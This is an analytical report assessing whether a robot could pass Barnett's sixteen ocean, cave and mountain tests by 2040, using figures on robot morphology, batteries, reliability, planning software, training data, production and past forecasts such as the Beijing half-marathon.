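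Caltech's M4 changes shape on a larger scale. It weighs about 6 kg and has four limbs, each ending in a wheel with a propeller inside. *Multi-Modal Mobility Morphobot (M4) with appendage repurposing for locomotion plasticity enhancement* (Sihite, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) lists eight things it can do, including flying, rolling, walking, crouching and grasping objects. M4 climbed a 45-degree slope by standing on two wheels and pushing with its propellers, but it could not climb the slope by walking or by rolling on four wheels.

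Changing shape also helps M4 get through narrow gaps. When rolling, it is 35 cm wide and high, so it could in principle fit through a 45 cm passage with 5 cm to spare on each side. In flight it spreads its limbs to about 70 cm.

M4 would use 13 to 80 times as much energy to fly a given distance as to roll it at the same speed. Each wheel motor draws 12 to 36 watts and each propeller motor 480 to 960 watts. With all four motors of either kind running, M4 uses 48 to 144 watts to roll and 1.9 to 3.8 kilowatts to fly.

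The robot's 590 g battery holds about 89 Wh, or only 150 Wh/kg. That would power it for between 37 minutes and nearly two hours on wheels, but only 1.4 to 2.8 minutes in the air. Flying up Barnett's 152 m shaft at the required speed would take 2.1 minutes, so a single ascent could empty the battery.

Most of M4's other abilities are compromised too. Sihite and colleagues explain that walking and rolling need strong motors and rugged parts, whose bulk makes flying harder. Tyre assemblies and wheel motors account for 35% of M4's weight, much of which a pure drone would not need. M4 can carry little extra equipment, because its propellers lift about 9 kg in all and 3 kg of added weight would leave no thrust to gain height. It walks stiffly because its legs have no knees, and its hands can only grasp. M4 cannot swim. In an outdoor test, it rolled to the edge of a pond and flew across under remote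 control.

Retractable limbs could help a walking robot swim faster. Jin and colleagues describe a spherical robot that walks on four legs and retracts them into its shell to swim with water jets. This is close to what Barnett's swimmer would need, although a sphere has much more drag than a slender hull and little room inside for equipment.

Robots can also use add-on parts for particular jobs. *A Bipedal Robotic Platform Leveraging Reconfigurable Locomotion Policies* (Sun, Li and Teng, 2025) describes a 370 g robot that can jump, crawl, roll, fly and move on water. To swim, it needs a foam float and two paddles. Sun, Li and Teng note that extra functions tend to impair the others because they add weight and drag and leave the moving parts less room.

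Larger modules would resolve most of the physical conflicts. A robot could use a streamlined shell with a 47 kg battery in the ocean and climb the mountain without it, assuming Barnett accepts it as the same robot with and without the shell. Modules would help less in a partly flooded cave, where the robot would have to carry its swimming parts and attach them itself.

### A humanoid with equipment

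People handle a similar problem with ropes, fins and ice axes, and a humanoid robot could also use existing equipment instead of changing its body. Barnett's wording suits this approach. Manifold gives one ocean requirement as "proficiency in utilizing underwater propulsion systems", which could describe a robot holding a diver propulsion vehicle, a small electric scooter that pulls a diver along. One mountain requirement explicitly mentions equipment.

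Engineers at Caltech have tried something similar on land and in the air by modifying a Unitree G1, the same model as the humanoid that climbed Chimborazo, to carry M4 on its back. The humanoid can walk where M4 would struggle, then release it to fly or drive. This is a weak precedent for the bet because the system consists of two robots.

In a cave, the humanoid could push its equipment ahead through a squeeze and then turn sideways to follow. It could go up a shaft on a motorised rope clamp if it had already fixed a rope at the top. On a mountain, it would need crampons, axes and anchors, which manufacturers already make for human hands. With these tools, its hands and judgment would matter more than the shape of its body.

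The ocean is a bigger problem. Divers' scooters usually travel at only 3 to 6 km/h, and a humanoid pulled along at 16.1 km/h would need about 6.5 kilowatts because of the drag from its exposed limbs. Divers also don't go anywhere near 1,500 m, so manufacturers have had little reason to build scooters for that depth. The practical solution would be a streamlined vehicle that the robot climbs into, but a sceptical judge could reasonably say that the vehicle was swimming, not the robot. The humanoid would also need deep-sea joints and housings unless the vehicle had a pressure hull large enough to hold it.

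A robot that uses equipment or swaps modules looks the most likely of the three designs to succeed by 2040. Its developers could buy or adapt much of the hardware, and it would carry only what each test required. A single unchanging body would be the most convincing answer to Barnett's challenge, but it would have to carry the hardware for all three tests during each one.

### Energy for two weeks

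Every design would struggle to meet the two 14-day requirements, one in a dark cave and one above 8,000 m. A robot using a steady 100 watts, which is within SCALER's range, would need 33.6 kWh over 14 days. At 250 Wh/kg, the battery would weigh about 134 kg, nearly four times as much as a 35 kg robot.

A battery that large would also slow the robot down. The robot would weigh 169 kg in total, and at a cost of transport of 1, it would use all 100 watts to move at 6 cm/s. Even if the specific energy doubled to 500 Wh/kg, the battery would weigh 67 kg. Epoch AI puts the endurance of the best four-legged robots at about two hours, so one of them would need about 168 charges to work for 336 hours.

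The robot could stretch its battery life by resting most of the time. If it used 5 watts at rest and 100 watts at work, a 10 kg battery would last 14 days with 8.6 hours of work in total, or about 37 minutes a day. A sensor station that moves only occasionally might count as operating autonomously, but it would be a poor match for a question about exceptional performance, and Barnett could reject it.

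Spare batteries are a more convincing solution. A 10 kg battery would supply 100 watts for 25 hours, so the robot would need about 14 of them. It could place them along its route in advance, though carrying them there would also take energy. With a charging dock, a robot that ran for two hours and charged for one could work two-thirds of the time. At 1 m/s, it could travel no more than 3.6 km from the dock before turning back. The dock would need power from a cable or generator.

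Solar panels cannot work in a cave but could help on a mountain. A good panel collects roughly 1 kWh per square metre on a clear day, so supplying a steady 100 watts would take about 2.4 m² of panel, plus a battery for the night. At 8,000 m, a 97 km/h wind would push on a panel of that size facing it with a force of about 460 N, more than the weight of a 35 kg robot. The robot would have to fold the panel away in storms, when it would need more energy for heating.

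Other energy sources weigh less than rechargeable batteries but have their own drawbacks:

- Non-rechargeable lithium cells like those in Autosub would weigh 49 kg.
- A small petrol generator that turned 20% of the fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 14 kg of fuel. It could run in a well-ventilated cave, but it would struggle in the thin air at 8,000 m.
- A hydrogen fuel cell would need only about 2 kg of hydrogen, but the tank could weigh around 40 kg. It also needs oxygen.
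- The plutonium generator on NASA's Perseverance rover produces about 110 watts, weighs about 45 kg and runs for years. A private developer would be very unlikely to get permission to use one.

A 14-day test is therefore feasible if Barnett allows charging or stored batteries. Without either, the robot would have to be very heavy, stay idle most of the time or use far less power than current robots of its size.

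### Two weeks without a breakdown

Energy is no use if the robot breaks down. Engineers describe reliability by the mean time between failures, the average running time before a fault that stops the robot. If such faults occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a test is:

chance of success = exp(−length of test / mean time between failures)

The table applies this to four of the durations in Barnett's criteria.

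| Mean time between failures | 12-hour swim | 48 hours in murky water | 96-hour survey | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 30% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 100 hours | 89% | 62% | 38% | 3% |
| 1,000 hours | 99% | 95% | 91% | 71% |
| 3,200 hours | Over 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Developers rarely publish reliability figures for robots that work outdoors. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Hydrus has no official figures, even though several organisations use it commercially. Records of individual missions give a rough idea of how reliable these robots are.

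MARBLE's robots failed about once every hour and a half of work in the Subterranean Challenge final. CoSTAR's failed at least once every 50 minutes of combined running time in their practice run. These were research machines on a deliberately difficult course in 2021, and the samples are tiny, but both teams fell far short of 1,000 hours between failures.

Autosub did far better on its five-week voyage of about 840 hours. If its mean time between failures had been below 280 hours, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far. With a mean of 280 hours, it would have a 30% chance of lasting 14 days, and its true mean could be much higher. But Autosub swims slowly through open water with few moving parts, while a walking robot strikes the ground with every step.

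Indoor robots can also run for long periods. Epoch AI describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded napkins for 24 hours without human help. By the same reasoning, this shows only that its mean time between interventions was probably at least eight hours. Both results may overstate the robots' reliability, because developers are more likely to publicise a successful run than a failed one.

A combined robot has more parts that can fail. Suppose it depends on three separate systems, each with a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours, and a fault in any of them stops it. The robot would average only 333 hours between failures, and its chance of completing 14 days without one would be 36%, compared with 71% for a robot with one such system. Removing unused modules before a test would help, as would letting the robot recover from faults by itself. If it could recover from nine out of ten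 faults, such as a fall or a frozen program, it would run ten times as long on average before a fault stopped it.

The formula is also too simple for very harsh places. Abrasion, corrosion and repeated freezing wear parts out, so the fault rate may rise during the two weeks. However, Barnett sets no limit on the number of attempts and does not rule out repairs between them. At 100 hours between failures, a robot would have about an even chance of completing one 14-day test in 20 attempts. Each attempt would last four days on average, so all 20 would take around 80 days, plus time for repairs. That might be practical in an easily reached cave, but hardly above 8,000 m, where people might have to climb up and fetch the robot after each failure.

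## How far could better AI remove the obstacles?

Better software could take over some of the decisions about where a robot goes and how it moves, though it can't put more energy into a battery or stop a gearbox from wearing out. People still make many of those decisions. In Louisville, MARBLE's supervisor steered robots through a narrow corridor and through fog, and SCALER got past its slippery plate by repeating movements that people had worked out beforehand. Barnett's robot would have to make such decisions alone for days at a time, perhaps with a different body in each environment.

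### One planner for several bodies

Engineers usually write route-planning software for one kind of machine, so a team that uses drones and then adds a submersible has to redo much of the work. *OmniPlanner* (Zacharia, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that runs on drones, ground robots and underwater robots.

The shared part starts from a map that divides the surrounding space into small cubes, each of them free, occupied or unknown. The planner scatters random points through the free space, links the points between which the robot can safely travel, and finds the shortest route to each. It then scores every route by how much unknown space the sensors would reveal along it:

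score = e^(−a × change of direction) × sum of (new cubes seen from each point × e^(−b × distance to that point))

The constants a and b steer the robot towards views that are nearby and roughly straight ahead. For a ground robot in a simulated mine, b was 0.1 per metre, so a view from 10 m away counted for about 37% as much as the same view from where the robot stood. When no nearby route would reveal much, the planner switches to a sparser map of the whole area and sends the robot to a more promising branch. It also keeps calculating the route home and turns the robot back when there is only just enough time left for the trip.

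What the engineers rewrite for each body is the test of whether a point or link is safe:

- A drone must fit entirely inside free space.
- A ground robot must also have a height reading for the ground under the centre and corners of its footprint, and the slope must not be too steep.
- An underwater robot must fit, and must also stay within a set distance of a surface it has already mapped, so that it does not wander off into open water.

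Zacharia and colleagues tried the planner on eight field missions, with all the computing on board the robots.

| Place | Robot | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground mine | Drone | 169 m | 4.3 min |
| Underground mine | Walking | 358 m | 19.5 min |
| University campus | Walking | 1,229 m | 49.5 min |
| Forest | Walking, carrying a drone | 311 m on foot, 91 m in flight | 13.9 and 2.5 min |
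| Forest | Drone | 130 m | 5.1 min |
| Ship's ballast tank | Drone | 45 m | 4.2 min |
| Submarine bunker | Underwater | 239 m | 13.9 min |
| Submarine bunker | Underwater | 156 m | 8.2 min |

In the mine, the drone reached the end of several branches, flew back to unexplored ones each time, and then returned to its starting point. In the first forest, the walking robot released its drone when it came to ground it could not cross. Each robot ran its own copy of the planner, and the two exchanged maps when they were in radio contact.

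These journeys total 2.7 km in about two hours, so the planner has not been tested on anything like a 24 km cave. The walking robot averaged 1.1 km/h in the mine, more than twice the 0.5 km/h needed in a cave full of dead ends, but only for 20 minutes. The underwater robot moved at about 1 km/h, a sixteenth of Barnett's swimming speed, and trailed a cable for commands and data.

Being general seems to have reduced OmniPlanner's performance only slightly. In a simulated mine, it explored 95% of the space in 31 minutes on average, compared with 38 to 45 minutes for three other planners. When it only had to reach a series of targets, it took up to 8.6% longer than a planner built just for that task. However, OmniPlanner's developers ran these comparisons themselves, against planners from other teams or from their own earlier work.

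OmniPlanner cannot handle two of Barnett's hardest tests. It assumes that a robot can move in almost any direction from a standstill, as a drone or a hovering submersible can, but a fast, slender swimmer that steers with fins cannot. Zacharia and colleagues also say that a legged robot climbing over obstacles would need additional modelling, which must apply even more to one hanging from a rock face. In caves, the planner might miss a tight squeeze because it finds only the routes that its map and random points happen to capture. In the simulated caves, the cubes in its map were 20 cm across, as coarse as the cells in CERBERUS's route planner.

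The same Norwegian university has also made the sensors and computer portable between robots. *UniPilot* (Kulkarni, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2025) describes an 829 g unit that contains a lidar, a radar, cameras, an inertial sensor and a computer, with software for mapping, exploration and avoiding collisions. It attaches with four screws. On a drone, it sends its commands to the flight controller. On a walking robot, it needed a raised mount so the lidar could see the ground, and the software had to rule out routes over unsafe terrain.

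A drone carrying UniPilot explored part of a Norwegian mine, the dark cargo hold of an oil tanker and an industrial tank. A walking robot carrying it explored an underground site and returned by itself. Kulkarni and colleagues give no coverage figures or success rates, so the missions show that the unit can work on both kinds of robot but not how reliably. They designed it to draw less than 50 watts, about the load used in the cave survey's energy calculation. Its radar is useful in humid caves because droplets and dust disturb it less than they disturb a laser. But the unit is only meant for temperatures down to −20 °C, and it has no sonar for underwater use.

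### Controllers for unfamiliar bodies

OmniPlanner chooses a route and leaves control of the legs to other software, which engineers normally train for one particular robot. That would be a problem for a robot that swaps its feet for crampons or loses a motor halfway through a cave. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) claims to have a solution. The company trained one controller on 100,000 different simulated bodies, over about a thousand years of simulated time. Because the controller cannot memorise a way of walking that suits only one body, it has to infer what sort of body it is moving from the results of its commands.

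Skild AI then tested the controller on real robots that it had left out of training. When engineers cut off a four-legged robot's lower legs, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then started walking by swinging its thighs widely. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot took two or three seconds to start walking on its other three legs. The company also stood a four-legged robot upright, and the controller tried to make it walk like a small humanoid. The robot fell at first but succeeded on the third attempt, after the controller had received a record of the earlier ones.

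These are the company's own claims. It illustrates them with videos but gives no success rates, and they cover only walking and rolling. If they hold up, they matter most for the 14-day tests, because losing a joint would no longer stop a robot that can limp home. Learning by falling is less practical on the Eiger, where a fall could destroy the robot.

Skild AI's controller is a robot foundation model, a type of model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots or tasks. Epoch AI reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from such a model. In the best comparison it cites, the Toyota Research Institute tested an adapted foundation model against models trained for single tasks, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks.

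### Where robots already work alone

Epoch AI also rated 14 tasks by how close robots are to doing them without human control. The ratings for moving around differ sharply from those for handling objects.

| Epoch AI's rating | Industrial and household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | 2 | 0 |
| Significant limits in the lab | 5 | 0 |
| Validated in the lab | 3 | 0 |
| Pilot use | 0 | 2 |
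| Commercial use | 1 | 1 |

The one handling task robots do commercially is picking items in warehouses, which companies can arrange to suit the robot. Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots succeed at this task more than 99% of the time. Navigation tolerates larger errors than handling. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course and still arrive, but it will miss a glass if its reach is off by that much.

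Most of Barnett's cave and ocean requirements involve navigation. His mountain requirements depend much more on handling equipment, such as fitting an anchor into a crack, clipping a rope to it, or driving an axe into ice. The mountain requirements are therefore the part of the bet where robots have the weakest record on rock, and they also rely on the skills that robots perform worst indoors.

The navigation results also make the caves look somewhat easier than they are. The delivery robots that Epoch AI describes keep to small zones, and most of the robots that carry people or goods around buildings work in places they have already mapped. In Barnett's survey, the cave has to be unexplored. Success there depends on transfer, which means performing a skill in places, with objects or on bodies absent from the training data. Epoch AI calls it the main bottleneck and warns readers not to assume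 it unless a developer has demonstrated it.

The best evidence of transfer comes from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and the model then tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes almost as well as one trained in the test homes themselves, though it often failed at the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. The company reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans, and an average of about 52% on a selection of tasks from Holson's humanoid olympics. At that average rate, a robot would complete ten such tasks in a row, without retries, about once in 700 attempts. A robot can retry laundry any number of times, and a climbing robot can also retry an anchor if it notices that the first placement is bad, so recognising mistakes may matter as much as avoiding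 them.

### Could AI do the engineering?

If AI systems took over research, they might work on several of these problems together. An automated researcher could write a controller and test it in simulation. It could then find where the simulation differs from a real robot's behavior, correct the simulation, and use it to compare new robot bodies. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nearly 12 years before Barnett's deadline. OpenAI could miss that target, and an AI that is good at AI research might still be poor at mechanical engineering. But even if the system arrived several years late, it would have a long time to contribute to robotics before the deadline.

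In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate a more extreme possibility, that AI systems could run the mines, factories and power plants they depend on, and keep growing, even if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

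Cotra's case rests mainly on her view that robots' software is worse than their hardware. Factories already make thousands of humanoids a year, and she suspects that poor software is the main reason they are not very useful. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots more useful without new hardware. She also expects robots to learn many physical skills at about the same time from one broad course of training, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. Programmers had automated earlier skills, such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time. Cotra thinks a sufficiently capable AI could also handle an unfamiliar task by reading about it and experimenting.

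Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. A prototype may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He has also seen that machines spread slowly even once they work. Six years ago he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are not everywhere. Ten years ago, Waymo's driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, yet nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

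Lee adds that much practical knowledge is not written down. His example is the settings that keep a particular machine running in a Taiwanese chip factory, and a mountaineer's sense of whether ice will hold an axe is similar. Cotra replies that developers can train AI systems on such knowledge directly when it is profitable, and that smarter systems will need less of it because they will learn quickly by trial and error. This reply is stronger for chipmaking than for mountaineering, because an automated chip factory would be worth a great deal of money, while hardly anyone would pay for a robot that can climb the Eiger.

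Much of Lee's pessimism concerns cost and scale. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots, but Barnett's robot need only be a prototype. Lee's arguments about durability and incentives still apply. A robot that needs repairs every few days will probably not last 14 days in a cave. Lee also expects specialised robots with a human helper to remain cheaper than general ones for most jobs, in which case few companies would have a reason to build anything like Barnett's robot.

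Cotra's forecast can't be used directly as odds for the bet either. She thinks AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines instead of robots, so part of her probability doesn't involve humanoids. A self-sufficient AI economy could also use different machines for mines, seabeds and mountains. But an economy that could maintain all its own mines and factories could very likely build Barnett's robot if people or AIs wanted one. If Cotra is right about the next ten years, the robot would be feasible by about 2036.

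Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are even less help in judging whether the robot will exist by 2040. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition requires an AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI could meet it without being able to control a robot's legs. Engineers could also build a robot that passes Barnett's tests years before any AI could replace lawyers and accountants.

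### Touch and the shortage of data

Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the 1990s, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that expecting humanoids to match people at manual work within decades is "pure fantasy thinking". He says researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years, yet the usual hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

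Brooks's main objection is to how companies now train robots. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoids, record people doing chores on video and expect the robot to learn from the movements. Video doesn't record force or touch, which people constantly rely on when they use their hands. Brooks accepts that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech software, for example, starts with methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve the parts of a voice that listeners need. In the Asterisk debate, the moderator Clara Collier understood him to mean that robots lack even the sensors to record the right data about touch.

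She also mentioned seeing other people reply that robots might not need a human sense of touch, just as self-driving cars make up for weaker cameras with lidar and radar. There is some evidence for this. Brooks cites Holson's list of tasks to illustrate what humanoids can't do, and Physical Intelligence later got a robot to do several of them, including turning a key in a lock, which Holson had considered extremely hard without force sensing. The robot was about five times slower than a person, though, and the company did not show it working on other locks.

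Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but his argument does not depend on this financial interest. His argument applies less to Barnett's robot than to a household servant. A climbing robot needs to grip an axe and clip a carabiner, not button a shirt, and it can use spined grippers or purpose-made tools as hands. Some climbing grippers already check the force on a hold. Whether an anchor will stay in a crack is harder to judge by sight alone, so a poor sense of touch could still end the climb.

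Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest set of data from people operating robots by remote control amounted to about one year. At that rate, he says, collecting as much data for a robot as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years.

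Online video and simulation could supply more training data for robots, but both have limits. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. Simulation works well for walking and flying but is unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) also describes the data shortage as worst for manipulation and dexterity.

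The figure of 100,000 years holds only if collection stays at one year of data per year, and collection is already growing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If 20,000 robots recorded their work for half of each day, they would collect 10,000 years of data every year and close the gap in ten years. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Physical Intelligence says it collected under nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks, on top of its model's general training.

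The data has to be varied as well as plentiful. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, but sorting packages teaches a robot little about ice. Robots working in warehouses and homes could build up general skill with their hands, but few would collect data on frozen rock, so a climbing team would have to gather much of it itself.

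Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually arrive but disagrees with the optimists about when. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoids to perform surgery and replace factory workers within a few years. In the meantime, Goldberg advises combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules that engineers can understand, test and repair. OmniPlanner is a good example of such engineering, since it finds routes using geometry and a standard shortest-path calculation. Barnett's robot could be built this way, with a conventional planner for the cave, a controller trained in simulation for walking, and learned skills only for handling rope and rock. With that design, the data shortage would hold back the climb far more than the cave survey or the swim.

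### What would still take time

Better AI would improve perception and planning most. Developers can test this software in simulation far faster than real time and copy it to every robot at once. A better program could judge rough ground more accurately, plan through narrower gaps and recover from more falls, using the sensors robots already carry.

AI can also help with body design, but only in part, because somebody still has to build and test each version. Suppose one round of development takes 12 months to design, four to build and eight to test. If AI cut the design work to one month, a round would take 13 months instead of 24. Between March 2028 and the end of 2039, a team could then complete about 11 rounds instead of about six, and only about 12 even if design took no time.

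Physical limits also restrict what better AI could achieve. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines that move real loads can't improve the way digital technology did. Brooks says they may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall to a quarter but not to a thousandth. Price hardly matters for a single robot, but weight matters on a cliff, and software can't make a 35 kg robot lighter.

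AI would speed up battery research less. It could suggest promising materials, but chemists would still have to make the cells and charge them repeatedly until they wear out. At two full charges a day, a test of 1,000 charges takes more than 16 months. Engineers can shorten such tests by charging faster, but this may cause damage that normal use would not. Barnett's robot may not need a new battery chemistry if he allows charging docks or stored batteries.

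Better AI would not shorten the test needed to prove reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a robot averages at least 1,000 hours between failures, a team would need about 3,000 hours of running without a failure. That is 125 days for one robot or about 12 days for ten. A bigger budget would therefore help more than a better designer, because it would buy more robots to test at once, although AI could help to find the cause of each fault and so reduce the number of times the team has to restart the test. Sea trials also depend on ships and weather, and a team that needs a 9.1 m wave has to wait for one.

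High mountains have the slowest timetable. A team that began work after March 2028 would have 11 spring seasons on Everest before the deadline, from 2029 to 2039. It could practise on lower peaks and in cold chambers between seasons, and good simulations would help it learn more from each season. A storm, a refused permit or a broken robot could still set it back a year.

### One robot or ten million

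Building millions of robots is a separate source of delay. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, so the world's entire current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

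If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave aside robots that build other robots. Cotra would expect both assumptions to fail at some point, which would make their estimates too low for later years.

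Barnett's question requires only one robot, which a workshop could assemble with a few dozen reducers. A shortage that limits the world to 500,000 humanoids a year would not delay that robot. Mass production would still help by making parts cheaper and robots easier to replace. Chinese manufacturers already sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. But manufacturers will design most mass-produced robots for warehouses and homes, so a team that wanted joints to work at a depth of 1,500 m would probably still have to make them itself.

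## How well have earlier forecasts of robot feats done?

Nobody has yet tried to build Barnett's robot, but people have forecast other robot feats for decades, and the predicted dates for some of them have passed. Running is the closest comparison. AI researchers estimated in 2016 when robots would be able to do it, and robots have since raced over a measured course.

### The Beijing half-marathon

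On 19 April 2026, Flash, a humanoid robot made by the smartphone company Honor, ran a half-marathon (21.1 km) on the outskirts of Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the organisers' figures in Fortune (2026). That was 12% below the men's world record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before.

The robots had done far worse a year earlier. The 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, which is just under 8 km/h and 2.8 times as long as Kiplimo's record. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* that 21 robots started and six finished. Most could hardly move without remote control, and operators guided them the whole way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Teams could change batteries during the race, and Tiangong Ultra's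 did so three times. They could also send in a substitute robot if they accepted a time penalty.

More than 100 teams entered robots in the 2026 Beijing half-marathon, and at least four robots finished in under an hour. Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon* reports that robots and people followed the same route in separate lanes, and that the robots had three hours and 40 minutes to finish. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the time of any remote-controlled robot by 1.2.

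That rule decided the race, because a remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, crossed the line first in 48:19 but had an adjusted time of about 57:59. This put it behind Flash and two more of Honor's autonomous robots, which took about 51 and 53 minutes. Only about 40% of the robots steered themselves, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

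Flash still needed someone to help it up after it hit a railing near the end of the race. One such accident in 50 minutes hardly matters when there are staff all along the course, but it could end a 14-day stay in a cave.

The same machines were also fast over short distances. At a robot games event in Beijing that August, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 m in 8.86 seconds and Honor's robot ran it in 8.94, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) uses the name "Lightning" for Flash.

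Humanoids are still much less reliable on steps than on flat ground, as the race up Mount Taishan showed. None of Barnett's sixteen requirements involves running on flat ground.

### What AI researchers had expected

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will be able to do particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, from mid-2016. One task was for a two-legged robot to outrun the world's best human runners over 5 km of city streets. Only 28 people answered this item. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that the task would be feasible within 11.8 years, or by early 2028.

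At Flash's average pace, 5 km takes 11 minutes and 57 seconds. Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda set the track world record of 12:35 in 2020. Battery changes should not affect the comparison much, because a robot is unlikely to need one in a 12-minute run.

The Beijing race does not strictly meet the description. It was over the wrong distance, and the world's fastest runners did not compete. The men's winner took 1:07:47, more than ten minutes slower than the world record. The robots also had their own lanes, so they did not have to weave through a crowd.

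However, the survey was about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition used in 2023, under which a task is feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, a 5 km win was very probably feasible by April 2026, about two years before the date from the 2016 survey.

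The 2023 survey collected around 250 estimates for each task. Respondents gave at least an even chance that the 5 km race would be feasible by 2033. Among respondents asked for a year instead of a probability, the expected date was about three and a half years earlier than it had been in 2022. Flash ran only two and a half years after the survey.

One early arrival doesn't prove that the forecasters were too cautious. If they gave good even-odds dates for many tasks, about half of those tasks would arrive early and half late. The 2016 survey had two other physical tasks, and both came out worse for the optimists:

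- The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee by early 2022. Years after that date, Physical Intelligence's robot still had trouble with jeans.
- They expected a robot with general-purpose hardware to assemble any LEGO set by late 2024. No robot had publicly shown that ability by then.

Robots could run fast while they still had trouble handling trousers, although researchers had expected running to be the last of the three feats. This fits a broader pattern in which robots move around better than they handle objects.

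Respondents' forecasts have also changed a good deal. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared later surveys with the first one, from 2016. Of 18 tasks, the forecasts for 15 had moved later and three had moved earlier.

AI Impacts told survey respondents to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do the task, but Barnett requires somebody to do it. If the feat were feasible in 2039 but nobody had done it, his question would resolve as no.

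### Challenges with a deadline

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting probability. For Barnett's robot, the natural candidates are public challenges in which a sponsor described a physical feat and set a date.

| Challenge | Announced | First deadline | Outcome | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup: beat the human world champions at football with a team of humanoids | 1997 | 2050 | Still open | – |
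| DARPA Grand Challenge: drive about 230 km through desert with no driver | 2002 | March 2004 | Nobody got past 12 km; five vehicles finished a 212 km course in October 2005 | About 3 years |
| DARPA Urban Challenge: drive about 96 km in traffic with no driver | 2006 | November 2007 | Six vehicles finished | About 18 months |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE: land a private craft on the Moon, travel 500 m and send back video | 2007 | End of 2012 | No winner by the final deadline in March 2018 | Not achieved |
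| DARPA Robotics Challenge: eight disaster-response tasks | 2012 | December 2014 | Three robots completed all eight in June 2015 | About 3 years |
| Shell Ocean Discovery XPRIZE: map at least 250 km² of deep seabed in 24 hours | 2015 | End of 2018 | The winning team mapped more than 250 km² in late 2018 | About 3 years |
| DARPA Subterranean Challenge: find 40 objects underground in an hour | 2017 | 2021 | The best two teams found 23 each | Not fully achieved |

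Some of these challenges had a pass mark, so everyone could fail. The Subterranean Challenge and the Beijing half-marathon instead rewarded the best performance, so each was certain to have a winner, however few objects the teams found or however slow the runners were. Barnett's question has sixteen pass marks, and near misses don't count.

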